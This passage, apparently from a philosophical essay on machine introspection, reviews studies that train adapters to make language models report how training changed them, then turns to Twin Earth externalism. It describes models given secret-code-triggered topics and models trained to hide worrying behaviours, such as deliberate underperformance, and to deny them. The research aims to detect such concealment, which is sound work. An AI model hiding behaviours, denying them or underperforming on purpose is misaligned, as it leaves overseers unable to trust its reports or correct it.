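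Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, tried to make it harder for a model to give the right answer by association. They made 4,760 versions of a model, each with a different topic, such as basketball, that it brought up only when a message contained a secret code. They then trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to make a modified model name its topic without the code. They trained the adapter on 4,660 of the versions and tested it on the other 100.

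When the researchers asked the models what topic they had learned about, the models scored an average of 1.21 out of 5 without the adapter and 4.76 with it. The adapter worked for topics that weren't in its training data, so it had learned something quite general about how a topic shows up in altered weights. But it was useless when models that had learned news stories had to give the headline, and an adapter trained on headlines was also useless for topics.

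Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained an adapter on a wider range of behaviours. They tested it on 56 models that other researchers had trained to behave in worrying ways and to deny it. With the adapter, 50 of them correctly described their behaviour at least once. In a separate test, three smaller Qwen3 models described their new behaviours correctly less than 10 per cent of the time without an adapter, while the largest did so 77 per cent of the time with one.

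The adapter also gave false alarms. It reported deliberate underperformance in 33 per cent of answers from models that were doing this, and in 16 per cent of answers from models with other hidden behaviours. So its success with the 56 models does not mean that a user could trust a single answer.

These studies ask about the effects of training, but a model could answer correctly by naming a trait it has now. Shenoy and colleagues provide some evidence that this is part of what happens. They trained an adapter on a model that already had a hidden behaviour, without training it to report that behaviour. With the adapter, the model still reported the behaviour in 8 to 10 per cent of answers, compared with 22 to 26 per cent when they added the same behaviours after training the adapter. If the adapter let the model report only changes, the model should not have reported a behaviour that had been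 there from the start.

Yoshida and colleagues did ask for a comparison, namely whether retraining had made a model safer, riskier or neither in how it responded to a particular kind of harmful request. In their hardest test, both the retrained models and the kinds of harm were new to their add-on. The percentages of correct answers were as follows.

| Method | Qwen3-14B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
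| Guessing at random | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Always giving the commonest answer in the training examples | 48.4 | 51.0 |
| Asking the retrained model directly | 22.3 | 31.8 |
| Reading the model's internal states with a trained classifier | 45.0 | 47.1 |
| Using the trained add-on | 56.3 | 51.9 |

When the researchers asked directly, the models did worse than random guessing, which can happen if a model often gives an answer that is seldom right. The add-on did better, but for Gemma it barely beat always giving the same answer. The classifier, which read the model's states from outside, beat the add-on in some of the easier tests, so the add-on's success doesn't show that a model has any special access to how it has changed.

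In both kinds of experiment, the adapter had to learn from descriptions or measurements that researchers supplied. This need not matter to Michaelian, who thought that people with implanted machines in place of introspection would be no worse off. But the adapter has to be reliable for the kind of change in question, and Goel and colleagues' results show that success with one kind does not guarantee success with another.

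### From bread to chicory, and from water to twater

Even a model that named every injected concept would have passed only a fairly easy test. Telling a thought about bread from one about dust is like telling water from gin, which Sally can do as well as anyone. The chicory model needs to distinguish two concepts that go with the same word and nearly the same recipes. Researchers could test this by finding the pattern for "chicory" in the British model and in its retrained version, injecting each into the same model, and checking whether its reports distinguished them. Success would show that the model could detect a difference in its present state. To know that its concept had changed since last year, it would also need some record of the earlier concept.

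The Twin Earth case varies the surroundings and keeps the model the same, whereas all these experiments change something inside the model or compare models that differ inside. Lederman and Mahowald injected "water", among other concepts. If researchers on Twin Earth repeated the experiment on an exact duplicate of the model, they would find the same pattern for the word "water", and injecting it would produce the same answers equally often.

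If externalism is true of model states, the two models' reports would be about different liquids. If it is false, the reports might have the same content. The researchers' measurements would be the same either way. They also could not test whether the model can tell the two thoughts apart by injecting one and then the other, because the patterns for water and twater would be the same list of numbers.
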